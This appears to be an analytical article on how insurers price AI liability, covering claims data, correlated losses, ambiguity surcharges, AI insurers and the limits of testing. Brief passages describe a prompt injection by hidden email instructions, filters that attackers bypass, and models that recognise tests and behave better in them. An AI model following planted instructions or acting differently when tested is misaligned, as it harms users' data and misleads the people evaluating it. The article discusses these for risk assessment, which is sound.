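A developer knows about the lawsuits against itself, but an insurer with many customers knows what many firms have paid, including in settlements that never became public. For example, the cyber insurer Coalition used anonymised claims from more than 110,000 policyholders for its *Risk Intelligence Briefing*, which covers where AI has and has not yet caused spikes in claims, a comparison no single developer could make from its own records.

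Insurers can also use older claims to estimate AI losses. Trout and colleagues argue that a chatbot creates much the same legal risk as an employee when it reproduces copyrighted text, causes a data breach, defames someone or gives bad financial advice. An insurer may therefore have a fair idea of the average payment for an ordinary AI error before it has seen many AI claims.

But insurers do not always know which of their claims involve AI. In *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, Hinton (2026) reports that AI ranks second in the insurer Allianz's annual ranking of business risks but outside the top 20 in claims data. Many AI losses are recorded under cyber, product liability, or directors' and officers' liability, and Allianz says that most insurers are not yet set up to track them. Employees may also use AI tools without approval and leave no record of it.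 An insurer can therefore pay for an AI error without knowing it, and AI developers cannot correct how insurers record claims.

Some insurers have turned to court records. Armilla, which sells AI cover, built a litigation database to complement its technical evaluations and underwriting (*Navigating AI Litigation and Risk*, 2025). Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports, citing Gallagher Re, that US lawsuits over generative AI rose 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. That figure is hard to use because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so the starting number must have been very small.

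### 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson for the research organisation RAND (September 2026), is the broadest public comparison of AI incidents and lawsuits. They examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI and 249 lawsuits, drawn from two databases. As Hinton reports in *RAND Read The Filings* (2026), 599 of the incidents, or 84 percent, involved misinformation or deepfakes. Of the lawsuits, 150, or 60 percent, concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

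Most of the 249 lawsuits did not arise from the 713 incidents, so the ratio between them, 35 percent, is not the share of incidents that lead to a lawsuit. A publisher that sues over training data objects to how a company built its model, and would object even if the model never gave a wrong answer. Some victims may be unable to sue, such as the victim of a deepfake who never finds out who made it. The 713 incidents are also only those that became public, so even if every lawsuit matched an incident, the ratio would overstate the share of all incidents that reach court.

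The figures are more useful for showing which policyholders face claims now. An insurer of developers has to consider copyright, a risk that tests of a model's reliability do little to measure. An insurer of deployers has less evidence to use, because deployers barely appear in the data, according to *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026). That may mean that deployers are safe, that their disputes end privately, or that lawsuits against them are still to come.

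*Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of AI in US federal court opinions, also found a mismatch between documented incidents and the harms that courts deal with. The number of opinions had more than doubled since 2023, and judges mostly applied existing legal doctrines. Only about 13 percent of the relevant opinions involved generative AI. Opinions are a partial record of insurers' losses, because a dispute that settles early may not produce an opinion even if an insurer pays the settlement.

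Payments vary even more than claims do. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) describes a case in which Air Canada had to refund just $482, apart from its legal costs. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion over copyright infringement, about three million times as much and the largest copyright settlement in history according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Adding one settlement of that size to the ten $400,000 claims in the earlier example would raise the average payment to about $137 million. Neither insurers nor developers can estimate such an average from a handful of cases.

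Public records seldom help in estimating the size of losses, since Trout and colleagues know of few if any public incident databases that give exact costs. Trout also points out that courts in many places consider a defendant's insurance when setting damages, which tends to raise them.

### The incident-to-usage index

Trout and colleagues built their indices of incidents and usage to find out whether advanced AI is going wrong less often per use, much as road-safety researchers track deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: media-reported incidents, lawsuits, and one series each from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, such as removed content or banned accounts. Their usage index combines how many people use ChatGPT and Gemini, the volume of messages and text processed, and what businesses spend on access to models. Both indices start at 1 in 2023.

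By 2025 the incident index had reached about 3.8 and the usage index about 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by roughly 80 percent. Trout and colleagues recalculated this ratio leaving out one or two series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions.

The ratio instead rises sharply when media reports and lawsuits are excluded, leaving only the developers' own disclosures. This is partly because the companies published little for 2023. But the only comparison within a single company also shows much less improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by only about an eighth.

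Both results are hard to interpret. A company that looks harder for misuse finds more of it, and Trout and colleagues count harms that developers prevented alongside harms that happened. A policy change can also look like a wave of incidents. Trout and colleagues excluded the clean-up after OpenAI withdrew a feature that made shared chats discoverable, which would otherwise have accounted for more than 80 percent of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024. They also suspect that journalists increasingly ignore routine failures, which would make the fall in incidents look larger than it is. Consumer products dominate the usage figures, although an insurer of businesses cares more about what happens at work. Three annual figures are also too few to establish a statistical trend.

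The index is modest evidence that usage is growing faster than reported incidents. It gives no absolute failure rate, so an insurer cannot use it in the formula. It also doesn't measure the size of losses, and Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more serious, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If incidents per use fell by four-fifths while the average payment rose fivefold, the expected loss per use would stay the same, and the total expected loss would still rise with usage.

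### Hidden knowledge and shared ignorance

The developer has some of the information an insurer lacks and could share it (hidden knowledge). Neither of them has the rest (shared ignorance), so exchanging what they know wouldn't supply it. The four factors make it possible to see how much of the missing information is of each kind.

Suppose the insurer in the earlier example can only narrow each factor to between half and twice its true value. It estimates usage at between 250 million and one billion, incidents at between one and four per million, the share of incidents that become claims at between 0.5 and 2 percent, and the average payment at between $200,000 and $800,000. Multiplying the low figures gives an expected loss of $250,000, and multiplying the high ones gives $64 million.

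Now suppose the developer uses its records to prove that there are 500 million uses and that two per million go wrong. That disclosure alone greatly narrows the range, to between $1 million and $16 million. But if the developer knows no more than its insurer about claims and payments, its own estimate has the same sixteenfold range, and it has nothing left to disclose that would narrow it.

Real developers cannot supply the first two factors so exactly. They know past usage well, ordinary failures fairly well and rare failures poorly. Insurers also have information to disclose, since a developer facing its first lawsuit may know less about likely settlements than an insurer that has paid hundreds of similar claims.

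Developers hold logs of incidents and insurers hold files of claims, so neither knows alone what share of incidents become claims. They could estimate it by matching their records, but only for disputes that have ended. Companies exposed workers to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, and the most expensive lawsuits came decades later, so even a perfect match between incidents and claims in 1965 would have been falsely reassuring. Courts have yet to settle many legal questions about AI, so developers do not have the answers to disclose.

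Developers and insurers may have to estimate the largest losses from hypothetical scenarios. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. A developer could make the scenarios more realistic by explaining what its models can do. The insurer could then estimate what each disaster would cost, but both would still be guessing how often one would happen.

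## Is the information gap what keeps insurers away?

Developers and deployers can buy some insurance against AI losses, but often much less than they might need. CSIS calls information asymmetry the most fundamental reason. There are two rival explanations. One is that AI losses are so correlated that insurers could not afford them even if they knew everything the developers know. The other is that nobody can put a firm probability on these losses, a problem economists call ambiguity, and insurers tend to overprice or avoid ambiguous risks. Better information would reduce ambiguity much more than it would reduce correlation.

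### The cover now on sale

Insurers wrote most of today's standard business policies before generative AI was in wide use, and those policies are generally thought to cover it by default. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey of 600 people in six countries who help choose their companies' insurance. More than 60 percent of medium and large firms believed they already had cover for generative AI, according to the Geneva Association (2025), the international insurers' body that commissioned the survey.

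Many of these firms could lose that cover when they renew. Since January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, has offered optional generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such requests, a figure The Information first published in April. Approval lets an insurer exclude AI but does not require it to, so the approval rate does not show how many policies exclude AI.

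Some insurers sell AI cover explicitly. The specialist insurer CFC added it to seven product lines in June 2026. But specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, which would be ample for an accountancy firm but far too little for a large developer. OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover in October 2025, about a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

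### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic filed the public prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. The company warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). According to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026), it also named insurers' expertise as a possible limit. It told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement.

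A developer could help an insurer gain expertise, but disclosure would not supply capacity, which means capital. The prospectus is weak evidence of which is scarcer, however. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so they have good reason to include losses that only might happen. A developer is also unlikely to tell investors that its own secrecy makes it hard to insure.

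Low coverage limits also weaken a developer's reason to share what it knows. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, or $90 million a day. A $50 million policy would equal little more than half a day's revenue, and few companies would show an insurer their most sensitive records for so little coverage.

### Asymmetry and the Berliner criteria

Baruch Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks* set out nine criteria that insurers still use to judge whether they can cover a new risk. Jia and colleagues scored generative AI against these criteria. A summary by the Geneva Association highlights the three on which generative AI scored worst.

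| Criterion | What an insurer wants | Among the three worst? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | No |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | Yes |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | Yes |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to learn from | No |
| Information asymmetry | Customers with little hidden knowledge | Yes |
| Premiums | A price that covers costs and that customers can afford | No |
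| Limits | A maximum payment that customers find adequate | No |
| Public policy | Cover that fits society's values | No |
| Legality | Cover that complies with the law | No |

At one point, CSIS names loss frequency, rather than average loss, as a failure. The Geneva Association is more hopeful, because it expects enough AI losses in the medium term for insurers to estimate their frequency.

Two of the three worst scores therefore concern the size of losses, not who knows about them. But the scoring cannot show which problem matters most, because the criteria are unweighted, and Jia and colleagues call their assessment subjective. Low limits and high premiums also result from the shortage as much as they cause it.

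The survey offers some evidence of asymmetry. Firms that used generative AI often, or that had suffered severe failures, wanted more cover, and Jia and colleagues see this as a sign of potential adverse selection. But an insurer can ask applicants about their AI use and past failures. The survey also recorded what cover firms wanted to buy, not what they had bought.

Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine makes a stronger case in a contribution to the same study. Insurers can often judge a firm's exposure to hackers from public data, but firms use AI internally, so outsiders have little information about it. Asaka adds that AI products can fail through faults of their own, such as bias or invented facts, which are harder to identify than an outside attack.

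### Correlated losses under perfect information

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies with a limit of $1 million each, and knows that each has a 1 percent chance a year of a loss that reaches the limit. Its expected claims are $100 million a year, or $10,000 per policy, whether or not the losses are correlated. But the correlation determines how much capital the insurer needs to be sure it can pay.

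If the losses are independent, their standard deviation is about $10 million, so $30 million beyond the expected claims would cover the claims in almost any year. If all the policyholders use the same model and a defect in it would harm them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so it needs $9.9 billion beyond the expected claims. Investors might want a return of 8 percent a year for putting that money at risk, and the customers have to pay that return.

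| How losses occur | Capital beyond expected claims | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $30 million | $10,240 |
| Through three models that fail separately | $3.2 billion | about $35,900 |
| Through one shared model | $9.9 billion | $89,200 |

The three-model premium assumes that customers are split evenly among the models and that the insurer holds enough capital to cover one model failing in a year. The chance of two or more failing in the same year is about 3 in 10,000. An insurer can charge this premium only if it knows which model each customer uses. Otherwise it has to allow for all of them using the same one. A list of suppliers could therefore be worth more to this insurer than a better estimate of the failure rate. Even with the list, the premium is three and a half times what it would be for independent losses.

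Many customers would not pay that much. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than two thirds of respondents said they would pay at least 10 percent on top of their current insurance costs, which the association calls surprisingly high. For a firm that spends $200,000 a year on insurance, 10 percent is $20,000, enough to buy the cheapest policy in the table but neither of the others.

Insurers can also protect themselves by capping the total they could lose. An insurer prepared to lose $500 million to a single defect in an AI model can sell ten policies with limits of $50 million, or 500 with limits of $1 million. It would need such a cap even if it knew the model as well as the developer does.

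The whole market faces the same problem. The Geneva Association cites a Deloitte forecast that AI insurance could be a $4.7 billion market worldwide by 2032. If that means annual premiums, a full year of them would pay for about three settlements the size of Anthropic's. Insurers could draw on the capital that backs their other policies, such as home and car insurance, but they would then be risking it on losses they understand less well. CSIS compares a failure in a widely used model to terrorism or a pandemic, though it bases the comparison on how few companies supply the models, not on past claims.

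### What insurers charge for vague odds

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (1989), the psychologist Robin Hogarth and the economist Howard Kunreuther studied how vague odds affect insurance prices. They asked professional actuaries and other economically sophisticated people to price insurance as both buyers and sellers. Participants wanted extra compensation for ambiguity when a loss was unlikely, and less as it became more likely. They disliked ambiguity more as sellers than as buyers.

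In a later study, *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) asked actuaries to advise a manufacturer on the price of a warranty for 10,000 computers, each costing $100 to repair. The best estimate of the chance of a breakdown was 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. The study varied how much confidence the actuaries could have in that estimate, and whether the computers would break down independently or all together. The actuaries set considerably higher prices when the estimate was doubtful, and they also charged more when the computers would all fail together.

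Part of the extra premium that insurers charge when they are unsure of a risk is justified. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a loss at 10 percent and another at 30 percent, and the insurer trusts them equally. For a single policy, this is equivalent to a known chance of 20 percent. For two otherwise independent policies, the chance that both produce a claim is 4 percent if the insurer knows that the risk is 20 percent, but 5 percent if the experts disagree (the average of 1 and 9 percent). A mistaken estimate affects every policy at once, so uncertainty about the risk acts like a mild correlation between claims.

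If losses are already perfectly correlated, however, the insurer is in effect covering a single event. The standard theory of rational choice predicts that ambiguity will not raise the price in that case, but the actuaries still charged more when the risk was ambiguous.

Two of the actuaries wrote notes showing how they set their prices. One charged $35,000 to cover a 35 percent chance of losing $100,000 when the odds were firm. When the odds were vague, the same actuary added a "conf factor" of 25 percent and charged $43,750. The other, given a vague 1 percent chance of losing $100,000, divided the expected loss of $1,000 by 0.7 and rounded up to $1,450. The $1,450 price may overstate the charge for ambiguity, because an insurer would also divide by 0.7 to set aside 30 percent of the premium for expenses.

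Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, found the same dislike of ambiguity among underwriters and reinsurers. Some respondents volunteered that they would rather not cover such risks at all. Surcharges for ambiguity can also accumulate, because an underwriter may not realise that the actuary has already added one. If each adds 25 percent, the price is 56 percent above the expected loss. Insurance managers may also be protecting themselves, since their careers can suffer badly if the company fails. Dietz and Niehoerster (2019) report that insurers appear to set these surcharges by simple rules of thumb.

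These experiments used hypothetical contracts and much simpler risks than an AI developer's, so the 25 percent is a rough guide at best. Kunreuther and colleagues thought risks were hardest to insure when both the probability and the size of the loss were uncertain. That describes a developer's largest risks well, so insurers might add far more than 25 percent or refuse to quote.

### Developers, deployers and two older markets

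Each explanation leads to different expectations about who should struggle to find cover.

| Explanation | Where cover should be scarcest | What should bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Developers, who know most about their models | Disclosure and testing |
| Correlated losses | Developers of popular models, and deployers that share one | More capital, or customers spread across more models |
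| Ambiguity | Any new use of AI, especially where the danger is a rare disaster | Claims experience and settled law |

All three explanations are consistent with OpenAI's reported cover, which is larger than any specialist limit but small compared with the claims a developer may face. The exclusions are more informative because they affect ordinary businesses. An accountancy firm knows little more about the AI model it uses than its insurer does, so fear of better-informed customers cannot be the main reason so many insurers want the right to exclude AI from standard policies. CSIS's broader complaint, that insurers see too little of how their customers use AI, is a better explanation. Correlated losses are another, since thousands of standard policies may depend on one model.

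The insurer AXA XL sells an extension to its cyber policies that covers some generative AI risks, including contaminated training data. The Geneva Association notes that the extension applies mainly to companies that develop and deploy their own models, and may not protect users of services such as ChatGPT. If AXA XL's main worry were customers who know more about their risks than it does, it would be warier of companies that build models. Correlation could explain why it covers them, since companies with separate models are less likely to suffer the same failure. But a company that built its own model can also answer questions about it that a ChatGPT user cannot.

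Two older markets described by Kunreuther and colleagues help to separate the explanations. Californian homeowners have little private knowledge of when the next earthquake will strike. Most insurers were still reluctant to sell earthquake cover widely, even though it had been profitable, because a single earthquake could bankrupt them. Estimates put the property damage from a major earthquake near Los Angeles or San Francisco at around $45 billion in 1990 dollars.

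Underground storage tanks for petrol and chemicals were also hard to insure, though one tank's leak does not usually cause another's. Without regular inspections, insurers could not estimate the chance of a leak, and a leak could cost anywhere from $7,500 to more than $1 million. A test cost about $1,000, but many owners had not tested their tanks and may not have known the chance of a leak either.

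A chatbot's everyday mistakes are like the leaking tanks, because inspection can tell an insurer enough about the risk to price it. A defect in a model that thousands of businesses share is more like an earthquake, because it could cause losses for many of them at once.

### How much cover could information release?

Actuaries interviewed by Hogarth and Kunreuther said they judge a new risk in two steps. They first consider the largest possible loss and what it would do to the insurer's whole portfolio. If that is acceptable, they set a price that includes an extra charge for ambiguity. A better estimate of the average loss will therefore not sway an insurer that rejected a developer because the worst case was too large.

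The 10,000 policies show how much the size of the worst case matters. Suppose the insurer adds 25 percent of the expected loss, or $2,500 a policy, for ambiguity. Perfect knowledge of the odds would remove that charge, which is about a fifth of the $12,740 premium if losses are independent but less than 3 percent of the $91,700 premium if all the customers share one model.

Better information alone could therefore lead insurers to offer much more cover for deployers' ordinary errors. If insurers also knew which model each customer used, they could replace some blanket exclusions with a cap on their total exposure to each model. Some deployers would lose out, because insurers that could identify their riskiest customers would charge them more or turn them away.

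Developers would probably gain less. More insurers might join a policy like OpenAI's if they understood the risk, and the total could rise well above $300 million. But more disclosure would not provide the capital for a loss of tens of billions of dollars. Ambiguity about such a loss might also persist, because more data can narrow a range that experts agree on without settling a dispute between them. (*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?* describes an experiment that treated these as separate kinds of ambiguity in insurers' pricing of floods and hurricanes.)

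CSIS argues that every other obstacle becomes easier to remove once insurers have better information about the risks they are covering. That is plausible for pricing, but better information would only help insurers estimate how far the maximum possible loss exceeds what they can pay. For risks like earthquakes, Kunreuther and colleagues recommended both better risk assessment and government help with catastrophic losses.

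## What can hired technical evaluators tell an insurer?

An insurer that cannot judge an AI system can hire technical evaluators to test it. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms in the UK alone offer to check AI systems, though few if any are certified by the national accreditation service. Evaluators report how a system fails and, if they run enough tests, how often. The insurer must then use their report to set a price.

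### From questionnaire to premium

Trout and colleagues propose a simple pricing formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss, where exposure is the number of uses. The other terms in the brackets adjust the price for the system's design, the industry that uses it and the risk of correlated losses. The formula has no term for the insurer's expenses, so the margin has to cover those too.

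Suppose a travel company wants to insure an AI agent that handles one million customer requests a year. The insurer would start with a questionnaire asking how many requests the agent handles, whether it recommends refunds or pays them, and how often a person checks its work. The answers inform the exposure, system and sector terms. Trout and colleagues think some of the most useful questions are about the people in charge. An underwriter might ask these people to explain the "rule of two", under which an agent may have at most two of three powers: reading material from strangers, seeing private data, and sending messages or making important changes. An agent with all three could open a malicious email and follow a hidden instruction to send out customers' passport details.

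Applicants don't always answer correctly. Joerg Proeve, a former chief operating officer of a cyber insurance agency, recalls in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that firms used to tick "yes" when asked whether staff needed a second proof of identity to log in, but half the time they had not set up the check properly.

The insurer might next look at benchmark scores for the underlying model. These help it reject a weak system quickly or notice that a new version is worse than the last, but they don't directly provide any of the terms.

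To estimate the probability term, the insurer needs a performance evaluation, in which testers give the agent the kind of work it will do in practice. Suppose they send it 30,000 realistic requests and it makes six potentially costly errors, a rate of 200 per million. If an error costs $2,000 on average, counting the many that cost nothing, the expected loss at a million requests a year is $400,000. The insurer can calculate this without any claims history for AI agents. The evaluation also tests the travel company's own agent, whose instructions and filters may make it much safer or more dangerous than a rival's agent built on the same model. But with only six errors observed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 440 per million.

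The $2,000 figure has to come from another source, such as claims over similar mistakes by human staff. Red teaming helps estimate the upper end of the severity term. Testers might spend a week trying to make the agent refund strangers' holidays or reveal private data. If the worst they can obtain is a $500 voucher, the insurer has less to fear than if they can empty the refund account.

The last method is fault injection, which Trout and colleagues call chaos testing and which engineers at Netflix, Amazon and Google pioneered for other software. Testers break one part of a system and see what happens to the rest. For example, they might make the agent that looks up fares return invented prices, then check whether the booking agent detects the error. Trout and colleagues do not tie this method to one term, but it bears mainly on severity, because an error that spreads from agent to agent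 costs more than one that is contained.

The insurer can now apply the adjustments. Trout and colleagues recommend discounts for stronger safeguards, as in cyber insurance, where good security can earn up to 25 percent off. Their example is defences against instructions hidden in web pages and emails. One design, CaMeL, is guaranteed to block some attacks because it keeps the user's commands separate from the material the agent reads. Other defences look for suspicious text, and an inventive attacker can get past them. Suppose the travel company has a system factor of 0.9 for its safeguards, an industry factor of 1.1 and a factor of 1.25 for the risk of correlated losses. With a margin of 10 percent, the premium is $550,000.

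An insurer could easily count the same safeguard twice. If the agent's filters were on during the 30,000 tests, the failure rate already reflects them, and a further discount for the filters would make the premium too low.

Testing one customer cannot supply the accumulation factor, because it depends on what the insurer's other customers use. Even a list of suppliers might not be enough. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning, from research by Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, that losses can be correlated even when customers use different providers. Trout and colleagues think the danger is low or manageable for now and suggest managing it by excluding losses that originate in the underlying model, such as outages and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). To enforce that exclusion, a claims handler might have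 to rerun the customer's request on the model without the customer's additions, to see whether the model or the additions caused the error. The exclusion would also remove coverage for much of what customers want to insure.

### Munich Re and performance guarantees

The reinsurer Munich Re issued its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detects fraud. Its product, aiSure, pays when a system's measured performance falls below an agreed level. In one version, a company that sells AI guarantees the AI's performance to customers, and Munich Re pays the customers if the AI falls short. In another, a business insures itself against errors by AI it has built or bought. Separate versions cover lawsuits over discrimination and over AI output that resembles copyrighted work.

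Munich Re does the testing itself. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Munich Re first examines how the customer built the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses records of past performance to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. The premium depends on the model's quality and how stable its performance is.

A small difference in how much a detector's results vary can greatly change how often it misses a guaranteed target. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its detector will catch 99 percent of fraud each month, and its past results average 99.2 percent and follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 0.1 percentage points, the detector will miss the target about one month in 44. If it is 0.05 points, the detector will miss about one month in 30,000.

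The insurer and customer choose the target together. Mosaic Insurance offers up to €15 million of this kind of cover with aiSure. Its head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, told The Royal Gazette that Mosaic sets the threshold separately for each risk. Notes for the podcast Data Science Conversations describe guarantees of 99.9 percent for detecting card fraud and 100 percent for finding faults in solar panels.

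These tasks suit insurance because each answer is right or wrong and somebody eventually finds out which. In *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, Ge and Zhu (2023) show how to price such a task, using the example of software that diagnoses Covid-19. Testing the software on patients whose condition is known gives its rates of missed infections and false alarms. They calculate the cost of a false alarm from the patient's daily output, the days spent in quarantine and the share of output lost by working from home, which they put at 20 percent. A false alarm for someone who produces $250 a day and stays home for ten days therefore costs $500. They then add an allowance for unpredictable behaviour that the developer's efforts cannot reduce, and multiply the total by the number of users.

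A target for a general-purpose assistant is harder to write. A missed fraud shows up when the cardholder complains, but nobody may ever check whether an assistant's summary of a contract was correct.

### Armilla, AIUC and Testudo

Armilla sells liability insurance, which pays when an AI error leads to legal costs or compensation. It is a Lloyd's coverholder, which means insurers at Lloyd's have authorised it to write policies for them. Lloyd's says in *Armilla AI* that the company bases its underwriting on its own evaluations and audits of customers' models. According to Proeve, Armilla has evaluated over 500 systems. Chaucer, one of the insurers behind the policy, says it covers hallucinations, a decline in performance over time and other departures from expected behaviour. Armilla therefore covers the kind of error that Trout and colleagues would exclude if it came from the underlying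 model.

Armilla has also tested a system that others insured. MKIII, a start-up with 11 employees, screens mortgage applicants for US credit unions and community banks. Lucas reports in *AI makes mistakes?* that Armilla evaluated the software and helped to obtain cover from reinsurers, including Greenlight Re. The cover pays if the tool's errors cause more defaults than predicted, but not if a recession or higher interest rates cause them. Lenders have paid millions of dollars in total for tens of millions of dollars of cover. A claim could be hard to settle because a recession would raise defaults among both well-chosen and badly chosen borrowers.

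The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout, certifies an agent before insuring it. Its standard, AIUC-1, requires an agent to reach set scores in tests that AIUC repeats every quarter. ISO 42001, a better-known international standard, requires firms to test reliability but doesn't set a score. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the customer's safeguards and helps close them, then runs simulated attacks and other technical tests. Finally, an outside auditor such as Schellman examines the evidence. Sensiba, another audit firm, says the auditor also reviews the agent's code, settings and logs.

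The voice-AI company ElevenLabs was the first to take out a policy based on the certificate. The insurer Beazley underwrites the policy, which covers mistakes such as giving a customer incorrect information.

Testudo instead prices its cover from records of AI litigation, so it doesn't depend on a developer or deployer opening a system to testers. These records also show things that tests cannot, such as which failures lead people to sue and what they win. But Proeve calls the dataset thin, and past lawsuits are a poor guide to any one agent's failure rate. Testudo covers up to $9.25 million per customer, according to the trade site AgentInsured.

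| Seller | Who tests? | Who buys the cover? | Who pays claims? | What does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Munich Re | Sellers and users of AI | Munich Re | Losses when performance falls below an agreed level; some lawsuits |
| Armilla | Armilla | Developers and deployers | Chaucer and other insurers | Legal costs and compensation after AI errors |
| AIUC | AIUC, plus an outside auditor | Firms with certified agents | Beazley, in ElevenLabs' case | Harm from an agent's mistakes |
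| Testudo | Nobody; it uses litigation records | Businesses exposed to AI lawsuits | Insurers at Lloyd's, including Atrium and QBE | Liability for AI |

Harbor, a newer company, plans to rely less on tests done before a policy starts. It raised $10 million in October 2026 to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

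### What a clean result proves

Evaluators sometimes find no failures at all. To see what that proves, suppose the agent fails in a fraction p of uses. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 3,000, or one failure in 1,000 uses. The travel company's agent could therefore pass every test and still fail 1,000 times in a million requests. At $2,000 each, those failures would cost $2 million.

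The insurer's best estimate of the failure rate is lower than the upper bound. If it began by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, its average estimate after 3,000 clean tests would be about one in 3,000, which implies an expected loss of about $670,000. It would charge that amount plus a margin in case the estimate is wrong. An insurer that had tested hundreds of similar agents and seen how they performed afterwards could reasonably start from a lower estimate.

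Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. At ten cents each, the tests would cost $300,000, more than half of the travel company's premium. People could not read three million answers, so another AI model would probably have to grade them. If the grader detected only half of the failures, the insurer would need twice as many tests to reach the same bound.

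ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk, but the company has not published how many they passed. If they passed every test, and all the tests measured the same kind of failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 1,900. But passing a test for leaked data is little evidence that an agent won't invent a refund policy, so each category needs its own bound. If the tests were divided evenly, each category would have about 417, and its upper bound would be about one in 140, again assuming no failures.

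The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Evaluators often create tests by rewording a smaller number of scenarios. If 3,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 30 wordings each, and the agent treats every wording of a scenario alike, the insurer has only 100 independent results. The upper bound then rises to 3 percent, or $60 million a year for the travel company.

Common failures are much easier to measure than rare ones. If an agent fails 300 times in 30,000 independent tests, the 95 percent confidence interval for its failure rate is about 0.9 to 1.1 percent. An insurer can therefore price a fairly unreliable system with more confidence than an apparently perfect one. Michael von Gablenz of Munich Re has said that the company is comfortable covering error rates "from very low to high", because it can reflect them in the premium.

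### Why real use may differ from the tests

Test results predict losses only if the tests resemble the work the system actually does. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish two ways the work can come to differ from the tests. In covariate shift, the system receives different inputs, as when a bank that lends in cities starts to value farms. In concept drift, the correct output for the same inputs changes. A house with the same three bedrooms and garden may be worth much less after a crash. The podcast notes on Munich Re's products mention AI house-valuation systems that lost more than $300 million because they failed to adjust when prices fell. Those systems could have looked accurate in tests on earlier sales.

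Red-team results have the opposite problem, because the testers are trying to cause failures. If one attack in 50 succeeds, the agent will not necessarily fail on one in 50 ordinary requests. To use the figure in the formula, an insurer would need to know how often real attackers will try and how skilled they will be. A red team's failure to break a system shows only that one team did not find a way in during the time it had. That is weaker evidence than Trout and colleagues suggest when they write that a system which resists sustained attack has a smaller worst case.

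Random testing is particularly poor at finding rare disasters. Suppose the travel agent exposes the whole customer database once in every ten million requests, at a cost of $50 million. With a million requests a year, this adds $5 million to the expected annual loss, more than 12 times the cost of all the ordinary errors. The 30,000-request evaluation had a 0.3 percent chance of triggering it. A good red team might find the weakness, and the travel company could then fix it. But if the team found nothing, the insurer could not reliably tell whether the true rate was one in ten million or one in a billion.

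Some recent models can also recognise tests, and may behave better in them than in ordinary use. Suppose the travel company's agent fails once in 1,000 real requests but recognises 90 percent of tests and never fails in those. Its measured failure rate will be one in 10,000. More testing would not correct the error. Three million tests would produce about 300 failures instead of 3,000, and the insurer would become very confident in a figure ten times too low. Tests could also overstate the failure rate if a model takes risks in an exercise it treats as fictional. Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests look like real work or replaying old customer requests, and they can compare the results with logs from actual use if the customer provides them.

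### Do test scores predict claims?

Proeve argues that underwriters need a measurement that predicts how often losses occur, can be converted into an estimate of their size, and works across a whole portfolio. He has not seen anyone demonstrate one publicly. He adds that an AI system's hallucination rate changes with the questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business that uses it.

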